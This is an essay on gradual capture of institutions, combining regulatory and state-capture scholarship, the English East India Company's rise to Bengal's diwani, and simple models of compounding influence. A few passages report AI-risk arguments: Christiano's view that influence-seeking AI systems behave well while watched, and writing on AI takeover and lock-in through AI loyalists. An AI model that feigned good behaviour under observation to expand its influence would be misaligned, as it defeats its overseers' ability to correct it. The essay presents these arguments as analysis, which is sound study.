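# Gradual Capture of Institutions: How One Gain in Influence Eases the Next, and How Far Capture Can Be Undone

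## What gradual capture of institutions is and why it counts as a risk

Institutional capture occurs when a party with narrow interests steers an institution away from the people it should serve. The institution may be a town council, a regulatory agency, a court or a whole state. The party that gains control, the captor, may be a firm, a family, a political faction or some other agent. A captured institution usually keeps its name, staff and legal powers, and much of its daily work continues as before, so outsiders can be slow to notice. In Quebec, a 2011 inquiry found that municipal governments had been awarding contracts to construction companies that illegally financed political parties. The companies colluded to raise the base price of the work, and residents paid the difference (Dávid-Barrett, 2023, *State capture and development*).

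Scholars have argued longest over regulatory capture, the capture of an agency by the industry it regulates. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the result or process by which regulation "is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Their American example that comes closest to fitting this definition is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. At a Senate hearing in 1975, a Justice Department official testified that regulators, including the board, had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they supervised. Carpenter and Moss still find the proof incomplete, because there is little evidence that the airlines' own efforts produced the policy.

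State capture is a wider form, in which the captor gains control of a state's power to make, apply and enforce its rules. The term comes from work on the former Soviet bloc in the 1990s. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000) found that some firms there had been able to shape the rules to their own advantage. Dávid-Barrett extends the term to captors who also control how officials carry out the law and who disable accountability bodies (the courts, prosecutors, auditors, legislatures, media and others able to expose or stop them). In South Africa under President Jacob Zuma, the Gupta brothers, a business family, obtained dubious contracts from the state railway, electricity and arms companies. Zuma helped them partly because he wanted impunity after earlier corruption scandals.

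A company-state is a chartered company that also governs, taxes, makes treaties or wages war. The Dutch and English East India Companies are the standard examples. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, credit such companies with leading the first wave of European expansion in Asia, Africa and the Americas. A company-state can capture the governments it trades with, and it can also escape the control of the state that chartered it.

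### How small gains compound

Capture is gradual when it takes several steps, each step eases the next, and no single step looks decisive to the people who could have stopped it. The second condition matters most. If a builder bribes ten officials at the same price each, he accumulates ten contracts, but the eleventh will cost as much as the first. If the early contracts pay for a friendly auditor who makes later bribes safer and so cheaper, the builder has compounding influence, meaning influence that makes the next gain cheaper, likelier or harder to resist. In a real case from Dávid-Barrett's survey, Serbia's security services were at first a target of capture and later a driving force in capturing the rest of the state.

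*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) contains a bare formal version of the same process, written for competing providers of automated services. Let *q* be a provider's quality, *s* its share of the work and *ψ* a positive number that measures how much a provider learns from use. Then

*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + *ψs*(*t*).

Suppose one provider holds 60 per cent of the work and its only rival holds 40 per cent. In the next period the leader's quality rises by 0.6*ψ* and the rival's by 0.4*ψ*, so the gap between them grows by 0.2*ψ* even if no customer switches. Once customers respond to quality, the leader's share also rises and the gap widens further. The equation includes nothing that reduces the leader's gains. A real captor faces rivals, courts and angry citizens, and much of the argument about gradual capture is about how strongly they hold it back.

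The same paper explains why sensible people agree to each step. An organisation lets a system make recommendations, then carry out low-risk tasks, then use more tools, then handle exceptions. Each extension brings a tangible gain, while the loss of control is spread thinly across the whole organisation and appears in nobody's budget. A manager who weighs each proposal on its merits may therefore approve all of them. When a captor exploits this deliberately, it is usually called salami tactics, which means taking a large prize in slices that are each too small to be worth fighting over.

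### Coups, lobbying and drift

A coup also ends with a narrow party in control, but it happens at a definite time, when soldiers, judges and civil servants know they must decide whose orders to follow, and some may refuse. Gradual capture has no such moment, although the captor may have planned all of it from the start. Past cases give little reason to predict complete capture from a first step. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem for people choosing careers, notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that democracies seldom slide all the way to dictatorship.

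Capture differs from ordinary lobbying because it gives the winner influence over future decisions. Legislators cannot foresee every effect of a law and need affected groups to inform them, so a brewery does nothing improper merely by persuading a parliament to cut the duty on beer. The next year, it must make its case again on the same terms as everyone else. If the brewery instead wins the right to nominate the officials who set the duty, it gains influence over decisions that nobody has yet raised. Secrecy and money make lobbying more suspect, as Dávid-Barrett observes, but a corrupt decision does not by itself give the winner influence over later ones.

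In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence even if nobody is seizing it. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, mentions a version in which AI systems spread into so many settings that people can no longer understand the world well enough to shape it. He focuses on active takeover by AI systems and distinguishes three kinds of loss, which are also useful for describing capture by humans. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life. Disenfranchisement, in his usage, is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. In a single state, disenfranchisement can occur without incapacitation, since a rich and competent captor might keep citizens well fed and well housed while giving them no say in how their country develops.

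### Capture by whose standard?

Sceptics object that "capture" is just a name for influence one dislikes. Environmentalists and oil companies, for example, each complain of capture when an agency sides with the other, but not when it sides with them.

Carpenter and Moss concede a good deal of this. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators on left and right blamed captured regulators, mostly without solid evidence, and academics had hardly done better. The economist George Stigler had recommended inferring a regulation's true purpose from its effects, above all from who gained by it. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is bound to find some. Carpenter and Moss are equally critical of how writers have used a letter from 1892. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general,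 advised a railroad president to leave the young Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since with age it would come to take the railroads' view. Generations of writers have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it records only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter and is no evidence of what the Commission later did.

Carpenter and Moss would require anyone who alleges capture to first give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could overturn. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards a special interest, and that the special interest acted deliberately and with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that an industry benefited from a policy is not enough. Philip Wallach, reviewing their book for The New Rambler, thought this definition exceptionally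 demanding. Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, but they judge false alarms to be the more common error.

Intent is harder to prove when capture is gradual, because a patient captor leaves few instructions for an investigator to find. Dávid-Barrett describes appointees who anticipate what their patrons want and act on it without being asked, so no order exists. Investigators then have to infer intent from patterns, such as who chose the appointees, whom the appointees favoured and what happened to those who did not conform.

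The benchmark also allows for degrees of capture. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce the value of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new agency. Suppose a safety rule would be worth 100 to the public without interference. Capture is weak if special interests reduce that value to 60, and strong if they reduce it to minus 10. Evidence that an agency is captured therefore doesn't prove that it should be closed, though critics of regulation often treat it as proof.

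### A party that keeps winning

A popular party that wins four elections in a row and fills public posts with its supporters may have captured the state, or it may be governing as voters asked.

A party's popularity does not settle whether it is narrow. Some theorists take the repeated choices of democratic majorities as the best available measure of the public interest. But James Madison, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 that even a majority can be a faction if it acts against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community. On his view, a party is narrow when it serves only some of the people it answers for, however many votes it has.

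The law is not always a reliable benchmark either. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests statutory intent as a workable stand-in for the public interest, meaning what Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. This works tolerably when the suspected captor is an industry. But a party that writes the statutes, holds the presidency and chooses the judges can meet all three conditions by itself. The benchmark then has to be something the party has not rewritten, such as the earlier constitution or the plain function of the office.

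The function of the office is a more usable test of whether appointing supporters amounts to capture. A ministry should carry out the programme that voters chose, and putting supporters in charge of it is a large part of what elections are for. A court, an audit office or an election commission should serve the losing side as faithfully as the winning one. Appointing supporters there doesn't prove capture, since partisans can make honest judges, but it becomes capture when the appointees misuse the office to protect the party.

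Hungary under Viktor Orbán, as Dávid-Barrett described it in 2023, shows how hard it can be to separate legitimate reform from capture. Orbán's party returned to office with a supermajority large enough to amend the constitution lawfully. It then restricted the constitutional court's jurisdiction, changed how judges were appointed and let politicians assign cases to particular judges. A supporter could defend the first two changes as reforms that voters had authorised. The third is much harder to defend, because it does little to advance any policy programme and lets politicians send sensitive cases to friendly judges. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, the stepwise weakening of democratic checks by an elected government. For steps that remain open to honest dispute, it helps to ask whether the party could still lose an election and whether its successor would inherit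 offices that work.

### Why writers on long-term risk set it apart

Most writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects, has dealt with sudden disasters. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Gradual capture fits that definition badly, and in recent years some writers have argued that it needs separate treatment.

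An early and influential account of this risk is *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019). The first half of the essay argues that institutions pursue what they can measure, and that machine learning will make them much better at it. Police forces would reduce reported crimes rather than actual crimes, and companies would raise profits, eventually by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. People would be getting richer in the meantime. Christiano expected that there might be no single point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since the early stages would look much like familiar corporate lobbying. He thought that the picture of a malicious machine striking by surprise was probably wrong.

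In the second half, Christiano argues that selection favours patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. His examples include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns come to dominate a large system, without anyone designing this, unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back. The problem is harder in AI training, because a system that seeks influence has a strong reason to perform well while its trainers are watching, and rewarding apparent good behaviour teaches a system to appear well behaved. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He offered reasoning but no data, and said that any precise vision of catastrophe was unlikely to come true.

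His point about warnings applies well beyond AI. People usually accept a burdensome remedy only after a clear and frightening failure. Those who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one, so they may still be debating the burden of a remedy when a failure they can't recover from arrives. He also imagined a quieter ending, in which commanders of a heavily automated army issue an order and nothing happens.

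The distinction's current names come from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The decisive hypothesis is that AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which fabricated content has polluted public debate, criminals break into networked household devices, surveillance has spread through democracies and autocracies alike, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse. For example, more surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with still more surveillance.

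Accumulative risk and gradual capture overlap, but they are not the same. The path Kasirzadeh describes doesn't require anyone to take control, and it ends in breakdown, whereas a successful capture may leave an institution running smoothly for the wrong people. In both, the danger lies in the sequence of events, and responsibility is spread over so many people and years that no particular person had the duty to stop it.

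The orderly ending worries longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, because it could last. Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that religious practices and political institutions can survive for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But human followers die, quarrel and defect. A regime whose supporters were AI systems could secure their loyalty far more easily, and the paper warns that the regime's values might then persist more or less indefinitely.

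*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people could not deal with such problems as they emerge. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's. He argues that their feedback loops only ever reinforce the danger and their societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This is a serious criticism of any account of capture that lists a captor's gains and leaves out the defeats. Whether it succeeds depends on how the early steps affect the opposition. If courts, newspapers and rivals keep their strength, gradual capture gives them years to respond that they would not have had in a coup. Gradual capture is a special danger only when each step also removes some of the means of responding, so that the extra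 time helps the captor. Finding out how common that is takes evidence from actual cases.

### Removal, restoration and repair

Claims that someone has undone a capture are often hard to compare because "undone" can mean several things. It can mean removal, where the captor loses control; restoration, where the former holders of power regain it; or repair, where the institution works again for the people it should serve.

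Any of these can happen without the others. If a government takes a conquered province from a trading company and rules it directly, the company is gone, but the province's former rulers have regained nothing and its inhabitants may pay the same taxes to the government. If the old rulers return but run the treasury for the benefit of their relatives, there is restoration without repair. Repair can also happen without restoration, since a new agency with new staff may serve the public well even if nobody from the old one comes back.

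South Africa shows that institutions can still need repair after capture has been stopped. Dávid-Barrett counts it among the few countries that have stopped state capture, and gives much of the credit to legal officials, notably Thuli Madonsela, who published the first rigorous accounts of it as Public Protector, an independent watchdog. A public inquiry under Justice Zondo then established in detail what had gone wrong. Dávid-Barrett argues that South Africans can use the inquiry's findings to try to design more resilient institutions, but in 2023 most of that work was still to be done.

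## How the English East India Company went from trade to tax collection, 1600–1765

In 1600 the English East India Company was a group of London merchants with a royal licence and no land in Asia. By 1765 it held the right to tax Bengal, a province of some 20 million people and one of the richest in the Mughal empire. To gain that right, it needed permissions from the Mughal emperors and from the nawabs, provincial governors who became effectively independent rulers as the empire broke up after 1707. It also needed the Crown, and later Parliament, to keep excluding other English merchants from the trade.

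### From a charter to walled towns

Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the Company a monopoly of English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan, including all of Asia. Its members could pay for long voyages knowing that no other English ship could lawfully undercut them. But the Crown could cancel these privileges on two years' notice, as Bogart (2017) notes in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, and Asian rulers had no obligations to the Company. Clulow and Mostert (2018), in *The Dutch and English East India Companies*, describe Asia as crowded with states that had more resources than the leading European powers. The English trading post in Japan lasted only ten years.

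The Company therefore began by asking for favours. Sir Thomas Roe, James I's ambassador to the Mughal court, thought it "an error to seek garrisons and land wars in India", and according to Bhattacharya (1954) the Company followed his advice for nearly half a century. It opened its first trading post for Bengal in 1633. In 1651 the provincial governor, Prince Shuja, let it trade there free of customs for a fixed 3,000 rupees a year. Local officials went on demanding duties and presents, which reduced the value of the exemption. Even so, the Company was investing £150,000 a year in Bengal by 1680.

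By then the Company was also running towns. In 1687 it set up a corporation at Madras, modelled on Plymouth's, with a mayor and twelve aldermen. It struck coins, decided who in Madras could carry an umbrella (a mark of rank) and created admiralty courts that could seize the property of British subjects (Peers 2012, reviewing Philip Stern's *The Company-State*, 2011).

The Company's war against the Mughals in 1686–90 failed. A few years later the landlord Sobha Singh rebelled against the Mughal authorities in Bengal, who were alarmed enough to let European traders fortify their settlements, and the Company built Fort William at Calcutta. The French and the Dutch got the same permission, so it is not evidence that the English had special influence. In 1698 the Company also acquired the zamindari (the right to collect land revenue) of three villages on the site, which gave it a legal standing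 in the province.

Indian merchants came to Calcutta for the protection of its walls as well as for trade. Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, adds that the Company's employees, who also traded privately, brought little capital from Britain and borrowed most of what they needed from Indians. These loans gave the lenders a stake in the Company's survival. Europeans estimated that the town had more than 100,000 people by the mid-eighteenth century. Marshall suspects that this figure is grossly exaggerated, but he does not doubt that the town grew very fast, or that its growth moved a good deal of Bengal's wealth to a place the nawab could not easily reach.

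### The grant of 1717

In 1715 the Company sent an embassy to Delhi to have its scattered privileges confirmed for the whole empire. The embassy made no progress until its doctor cured the emperor, Farrukh Siyar, of a serious illness. The order that followed in 1717, which Banglapedia's *Farrukh Siyar’s Farman* lists clause by clause, let the Company carry its goods through Bengal free of customs for the same 3,000 rupees a year as before. Further instructions allowed the head of each trading post to issue passes that exempted goods from inspection. They also offered the Company the use of the nawab's mint three days a week and rights over more villages around Calcutta.

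The payment of three thousand rupees was worth a few hundred pounds, roughly a quarter of one per cent of purchases of £150,000, and it stayed the same while the trade grew. Murshid Quli Khan, who governed Bengal, saw that the privileges the emperor had granted in Delhi would cost the Bengal treasury money. He objected at once to the mint and to the transfer of 38 villages, and his officials gave the other privileges only lukewarm support.

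From then on the Company could accuse any officer who stopped its boats of defying the emperor. Its employees took more than the grant allowed. The exemption covered only the Company's own goods, as Banglapedia's *Dastak* explains, but private traders used the passes as well. They also entered trades in which the nawab had granted monopolies. By the 1750s the Company had a fortified town, a circle of Indian creditors and a disputed claim to trade untaxed, but it did not yet have any power over the nawab's government.

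### Paying for the monopoly in London

For a long time, the English state was the less reliable of the Company's two patrons. James I licensed rival voyages in 1604 and 1607, and in 1617 he chartered a Scottish East India Company, which the English company had to help buy out. In 1628 Charles I asked for a fifth of the Company's stock and profits. When the Company refused, he backed a competing syndicate, which credited him with £10,000 of its stock. The Company defended itself mainly with money, and Bogart has traced the sums.

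| Date | What the Company gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1641 | Pepper worth £63,283, as a forced loan to Charles I | The Crown never repaid about half |
| 1655 | £50,000 lent to the republican government | A new charter in 1657; after 1660 the restored monarchy annulled both charter and debt |
| 1660–62 | Gifts worth £4,000 and a loan of £10,000 | A charter from Charles II |
| 1666–78 | Loans of £120,000 and then £150,000 | A new charter in 1676 and an end to lawsuits over captured ships |
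| About 1681 | 10,000 guineas, with a promise of the same every New Year | Charles II refused a rival group that had raised £1 million |
| 1709 | £1.2 million, free of interest | Monopoly for at least eighteen years |
| 1730 | £200,000 and a lower interest rate on the state's debt | Monopoly until at least 1769 |
| 1744 | £1 million lent at 3 per cent | Monopoly until at least 1780 |

Until the end of the seventeenth century, the Company repeatedly paid to keep its trading monopoly, at a rising price. It could lose the monopoly whenever the regime changed, and it nearly did in the 1690s when power shifted between parties. Its supporters were mostly Tories. Bogart counted how often members of the 1690–95 Parliament acted for or against the Company, and found that Tories made 30 of the 51 friendly interventions and only 20 of the 84 hostile ones. In 1695 the Commons investigated claims that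 the Company had spent more than £200,000 to influence the king and members of Parliament.

Then the Whigs came to power, and William III needed money for his war with France. The Company offered to lend £500,000. A syndicate with Whig connections offered £2 million at twice the interest rate, on condition that it receive the monopoly, and Parliament accepted the larger loan. The Act that created this New East India Company is usually dated 1698, though Bogart gives 1697. It let the old company trade only until September 1701. The old company used that time to press for a merger. The two companies agreed to merge as the Tories regained influence, and they completed the merger in 1709.

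The merger made the Company much harder to dislodge, because the state now owed it £3.2 million and could not end the monopoly without first repaying the debt. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool offered to raise the money, but the Commons rejected their offer by 223 votes to 138. The Company also had eight or nine current or former directors in the Parliament of 1722–27. Two thirds of them were Whigs, by then the dominant party, and Bogart takes this as one sign that the Company deliberately courted the Whig leadership. The evidence is weak, since two or three men could have changed the proportion, and so small a group could not carry a vote in a house of 558.

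Bogart gives more weight to changes in the state. Party conflict had cooled, tax revenue had grown, and governments had learned to borrow cheaply from the public, so they had less need to press the Company for money in an emergency. After 1744 Parliament left the monopoly alone until the agreed term ran out. If Bogart is right, the Company was safer not only because its influence had compounded but also because the state had become strong enough to keep its promises.

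The Company had acquired a strong claim on the state's protection. When the French threatened its Indian settlements in 1747, it asked for warships, and ministers sent them along with royal troops. In 1756 the directors reminded a minister that duties on Asian goods brought the government four times what shareholders received in dividends, and that losing the settlements would shake public credit. Marshall thinks no government of the time could have ignored such an appeal.

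### From hired soldiers to the revenue of Bengal

Before the 1740s the Company kept a few hundred soldiers at each of its three main towns. Its forces grew after war between Britain and France reached India in 1744. The French had begun to raise troops for Indian princes in return for grants of tax revenue. The English did the same for a rival claimant on the south-east coast, and both sides drilled Indian soldiers, called sepoys, in the European manner. When a crisis came in Bengal, the Company had a force at Madras to send there.

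The crisis began in 1756, when a new nawab, Siraj-ud-daula, gave the Company an ultimatum. He had grounds for complaint, since the Company had misused its duty-free privileges and built fortifications without permission, as the Deccan Herald's *A battle of perceptions* notes. The Company rejected the ultimatum, and he seized Calcutta. Robert Clive brought a force north from Madras and retook the city.

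Clive found allies inside the nawab's government. The Jagat Seths, the banking family that managed the nawabs' finances, feared that Siraj-ud-daula would confiscate their fortune. According to the National Army Museum, they and Clive secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. Siraj-ud-daula had already demoted Mir Jafar and alienated Rai Durlabh, another powerful figure at court. CAPASIA's *Armenian Portfolio Capitalists and the Advent of East India Company Rule* reports that three Armenian merchant brothers are also said to have joined the plot. Bhattacharya thinks the wealthy merchants' choice followed from half a century of shared business with the English. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy is more cautious in *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010), pointing out that Indian financiers and the Company often distrusted each other deeply, so their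 cooperation in 1757 does not prove a settled alliance.

The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Roy puts the Company's force at about 3,000 men and the nawab's at 50,000. UCLA's *Battle of Plassey* holds that Mir Jafar's defection and widespread bribery had decided the outcome before the fighting started. Marshall gives more weight to drilled infantry and field guns. The conspiracy is probably the better explanation, because the battle lasted a few hours and the commander of the nawab's army had changed sides.

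Victory at Plassey gave the Company a nawab who depended on its soldiers. It charged him for his defence by taking larger and larger assignments of revenue, while its employees broke into Bengal's internal trade. The army and the navy each received about £275,000 to share out, and Clive and other commanders received fortunes on top of that. The Company deposed one nawab in 1760 and another in 1763. The second, Mir Kasim, fought back with the help of the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. The Company defeated all three at Buxar in 1764 with 5,300 sepoys, 850 Europeans and 20 guns. Marshall calls the battle very hard-fought, and it is much better evidence than Plassey for his argument about the Company's military skill.

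In the settlement of 1765, the defeated Mughal emperor granted the Company the diwani, the office in charge of Bengal's civil administration and land revenue. Marshall puts that revenue at about £3 million a year. At first the Company ran the office as it had been run before, leaving a nawab in place and relying on the same landlords and tax contractors. But the revenue now paid for the Company's army and for a much larger volume of goods to sell in London.

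In 1767, British ministers tried and failed to claim the new revenue for the state, as *The British Enlightenment and Ideas of Empire in India 1756-1773* (2005) recounts. They settled for £400,000 a year.

### How taxes changed the means of war

Once the Company had Bengal, it could keep soldiers in peacetime, promise them regular pay and, later, offer them pensions. British revenue in India rose from about £3 million in the mid-1760s to £8 million in 1800 and £13 million in 1818, according to Roy. He counts 35,000 soldiers in 1779, about 70,000 in the 1790s and 153,000 in 1808, compared with 3,000 at Plassey. The comparison is rough because the Plassey figure covers a force in the field and the 1808 figure a whole standing army, but counting methods alone cannot explain a fiftyfold increase. Direct military spending took 81 per cent of the Company's revenue in its three main territories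 in 1796–97.

Other Indian rulers also spent most of their income on war, yet their revenues shrank. Roy (2013) attributes the difference to how taxable resources, rivals' strategies and institutional choices interacted.

Bengal was better land to tax, yielding about £52 a square mile in 1795. The territory of the Peshwa, who headed the Maratha states of western and central India, yielded about £33 in 1800, and Mysore in the south about £14 in 1799. A ruler with poor, scattered territory had to spend more on governing for each pound he collected.

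The Marathas had made up for poor land by raiding richer provinces and taking tribute from them. They rewarded commanders with rights over taxes, so a long war left the treasury with less to spend on the next one. Defeat by an Afghan-led alliance at Panipat in 1761 curbed their conquests and, in time, the flow of tribute. The Peshwa's revenue fell from £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813. Maratha armies came to rely more on irregular horsemen. These men owned their horses and received no compensation for losing them, so they fought cautiously.

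The Company had no old military families to satisfy. It made landlords' estates easier to sell and auctioned the estates of those who fell behind with their taxes, a system it made permanent in 1793. Bengal's revenue rose from close to £2 million under the last nawabs to over £5 million about 25 years after the takeover. Roy attributes the whole increase to taking more from the landlords rather than to better harvests.

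Bengal's fertile land and taxes do not explain the Company's first victories, which came before it controlled those taxes. The nawabs had held the same land and lost. Revenue did not jump after 1765, the famine of 1770 destroyed some of the early gains, and by 1773 the Company needed an emergency loan of £1.4 million from the British government. It fought its later wars largely on credit, raising 90 per cent of the finance in India. Roy's evidence suggests that how much a ruler could borrow depended on what he could tax, so Bengal helped even when its revenue did not cover the Company's expenses.

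### Did traders drift into rule?

Histories of the Company long treated it as a peaceful trader until about 1757, when French attacks and the collapse of Mughal order forced it to act. Much of the evidence from London supports this view. The directors repeatedly forbade their employees to meddle in Indian politics or acquire territory, and the Company's own exports from India had hardly grown since the 1720s. On this reading, the charter, the forts and the grant of 1717 are only background, and the Company took over Bengal openly, by war, in eight years, which looks closer to a coup than to gradual capture. Influence can compound without a plan, so the directors' opposition to expansion does not rule out gradual capture, but the case for it still requires evidence that the earlier privileges made the conquest easier.

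Stern's *The Company-State* describes an organisation that collected taxes, looked after public health, founded colonies and made war well before the mid-eighteenth century, rather than a trader that later strayed into government. Critics in England at the time attacked its admiralty courts and its executions on St Helena as threats to Parliament's supremacy. History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* likewise argues that the British had thought of taking Indian territory by force before the 1740s, since a powerful expedition sailed for Bengal in the 1680s. Raianu (2025) calls Stern's book a landmark and finds its main argument persuasive.

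If Stern is right, the diwani extended to a whole province what the Company already did in its towns, and the process lasted a century and a half. This gives some support to the case for gradual capture, but governing Madras was not the same as steering the government of Bengal. Clulow and Mostert, who take up Stern's proposal to treat the Company as a "body-politic on its own terms", stress how often Asian states frustrated it. In many places, the Company had the legal powers of a government but did not capture any institutions.

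The more damaging disagreement is about Bengal. Marshall's account depends on the growth of Calcutta and on ties with Indian merchants. His critics, above all the historian Sushil Chaudhury, reply that the British mattered little in Bengal's commerce until they carried out an armed coup for their own purposes. *A new look at the Plassey conspiracy*, Dawn's review of Chaudhury's work, traces the plot largely to the Company's fear of French competition. If the critics are right, the Company's political power in Bengal did not grow out of its commercial weight, and the army from Madras must account for most of it. Marshall admits that the relative size of British and Asian trade is disputed, so the question remains open.

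Some of the people closest to the process saw what was happening. Murshid Quli Khan resisted the grant of 1717, and Siraj-ud-daula attacked Calcutta when he thought the Company had gone too far. The steps looked harmless mainly from Delhi and London. The directors opposed conquest in principle but never gave back what the Company had conquered, and slow communications left decisions to men in India who could grow rich from them. Most of those men wanted trading concessions, revenue grants or a friendlier nawab. Clive suggested ruling Bengal outright in a letter to the minister William Pitt in 1759, but by Marshall's account he did not seriously plan to take "the whole for the Company" until 1765, when the nawab's government could no longer stop him.

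## Gains in influence that pay for further gains

Once the East India Company held Bengal's revenue, it could pay for a larger army, which could win it more land to tax. In this simplest form of compounding influence, a captor gains a position that yields something useful for winning the next one. Positions can also yield things other than money. A seat on a licensing board brings information about which firms are applying and how badly they need the licence. A ministry brings jobs to hand out, and a legislative majority can rewrite the rules of the next contest. Through a separate mechanism, a concession may also weaken whoever grants it, as in a bargaining model by the political scientist James Fearon.

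### Two rivals and a growing number of posts

Suppose factions A and B compete for posts in an administration that keeps adding new ones. A holds a share *s* of the posts and B holds the rest. Let A's chance of winning the next post be

*p* = *s*ᵏ / (*s*ᵏ + (1 − *s*)ᵏ).

The exponent *k* measures how strongly the posts a faction already holds affect its chances in the next contest. At *k* = 0, each faction has an even chance, however many posts it holds. In the table, A starts with 55 posts and B with 45, and the third column assumes that neither has unusual luck afterwards.

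| *k* | A's chance of the next post | A's share at 1,600 posts | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 51% | The factions end up level |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | A's share settles at a level that depends on early luck |
| 2 | 60% | 87% | One faction wins every further post |

At *k* = 0.5, each post A wins makes it more likely to win the next, so its influence compounds. But its chance of winning the next post is lower than its current share, and its lead shrinks. The same happens at any *k* between 0 and 1, so compounding influence is not enough for a takeover.

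The case of *k* = 1 is known as the Pólya urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn of red and blue balls and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, but the first few draws strongly affect where it settles. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely. If it starts with 11 red balls and 9 blue, red has about one chance in three of ending up in the minority. With 55 red and 45 blue, the same proportion, that falls to about one in six. Neither colour ever takes over completely, and the leader's expected share never changes.

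Above *k* = 1, the leader's chance of winning the next post exceeds its share, so its lead tends to grow. From some point on, one faction wins every new post. The faction that started behind can still end up in this position, as B does in about 4 per cent of cases at *k* = 2.

Real posts also change hands through elections, dismissals and deaths, which this model does not include. The value of *k* is unlikely to stay constant, because rules often have thresholds. A party with 49 per cent of the seats in a parliament can pass nothing alone, while one with 51 per cent can pass almost anything, so a small gain near the middle adds far more influence than the same gain elsewhere.

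### Increasing returns in politics

Economists say a process has increasing returns when each step in one direction makes the next one more rewarding. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that such processes are likely to be common in politics. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes his four reasons: politics depends on collective action, institutions are dense, people with authority can use it to widen inequalities of power, and politics is complex and opaque.

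Using authority to gain more authority bears most directly on capture, but the other mechanisms also help a captor. Supporters prefer to join a side that others are joining. Citizens who can't tell which rule is costing them money will struggle to get it repealed. People also adapt to whatever institutions reward. The economic historian Douglass North, whom the Sunlight Foundation quotes, observed that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

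None of this shows that *k* is above 1 in a given country. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that people applied the term "path dependence" to almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns. This matters because an early advantage can last forever without growing, as in the Pólya urn. A family that has held the same governorship for a century may just have been lucky at the start. Pierson (2015), in *Power and path dependence*, acknowledged that scholars of American politics who looked for decisive advantages from greater resources had mostly not found them, though he linked this to the discipline's retreat from studying power.

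### What capture earned in 22 countries

Some of the best-known measurements come from the former Soviet bloc. Between June and August 1999, interviewers for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development questioned managers and owners of firms in 22 countries. They usually visited 125 to 150 firms per country, but 552 in Russia. Hellman and colleagues used the answers to separate kinds of dealing that earlier work had tended to group together as corruption.

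Administrative corruption, or petty bribery, changes how officials apply an existing rule, as when a shopkeeper pays an inspector to overlook a missing permit. In this survey, capture means paying officials privately to shape the rules themselves. Influence means shaping the rules without such payments, usually through size, state ownership or long acquaintance with officials. The survey's definition of capture leaves out politicians who capture their own state and firms that use threats instead of bribes.

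Firms reported how much several practices had affected their business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court rulings, illicit party donations, and the misuse of central bank funds. The average proportion reporting a significant effect ranged from 6 per cent in Uzbekistan to 41 per cent in Azerbaijan. Hellman and colleagues divided the countries into eleven with high capture and eleven with low capture. A low score did not guarantee honest government. The low group included Hungary and Slovenia but also Belarus and Uzbekistan, perhaps because private firms in those two authoritarian states were too weak to capture the government.

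The interviewers also asked which firms made such payments, and on average about 9 per cent of the firms sampled in each country did. These captors were mostly new private firms with insecure property and poor access to officials, while the influential firms were mostly large and state-owned. The survey included few of the very rich businessmen known as oligarchs, and Hellman and colleagues thought of its captors as oligarchs at an early stage.

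In the high-capture countries, captors' sales grew by 31 per cent in real terms over three years, while other firms' sales grew by 8 per cent. In the low-capture countries, captors' sales grew by 13 per cent and other firms' by 21 per cent, but that gap could be due to chance. *State Capture in Transition*, a later submission by Hellman and Kaufmann to South Africa's Zondo inquiry, reports a smaller advantage for captors in high-capture countries, with growth more than double that of other firms.

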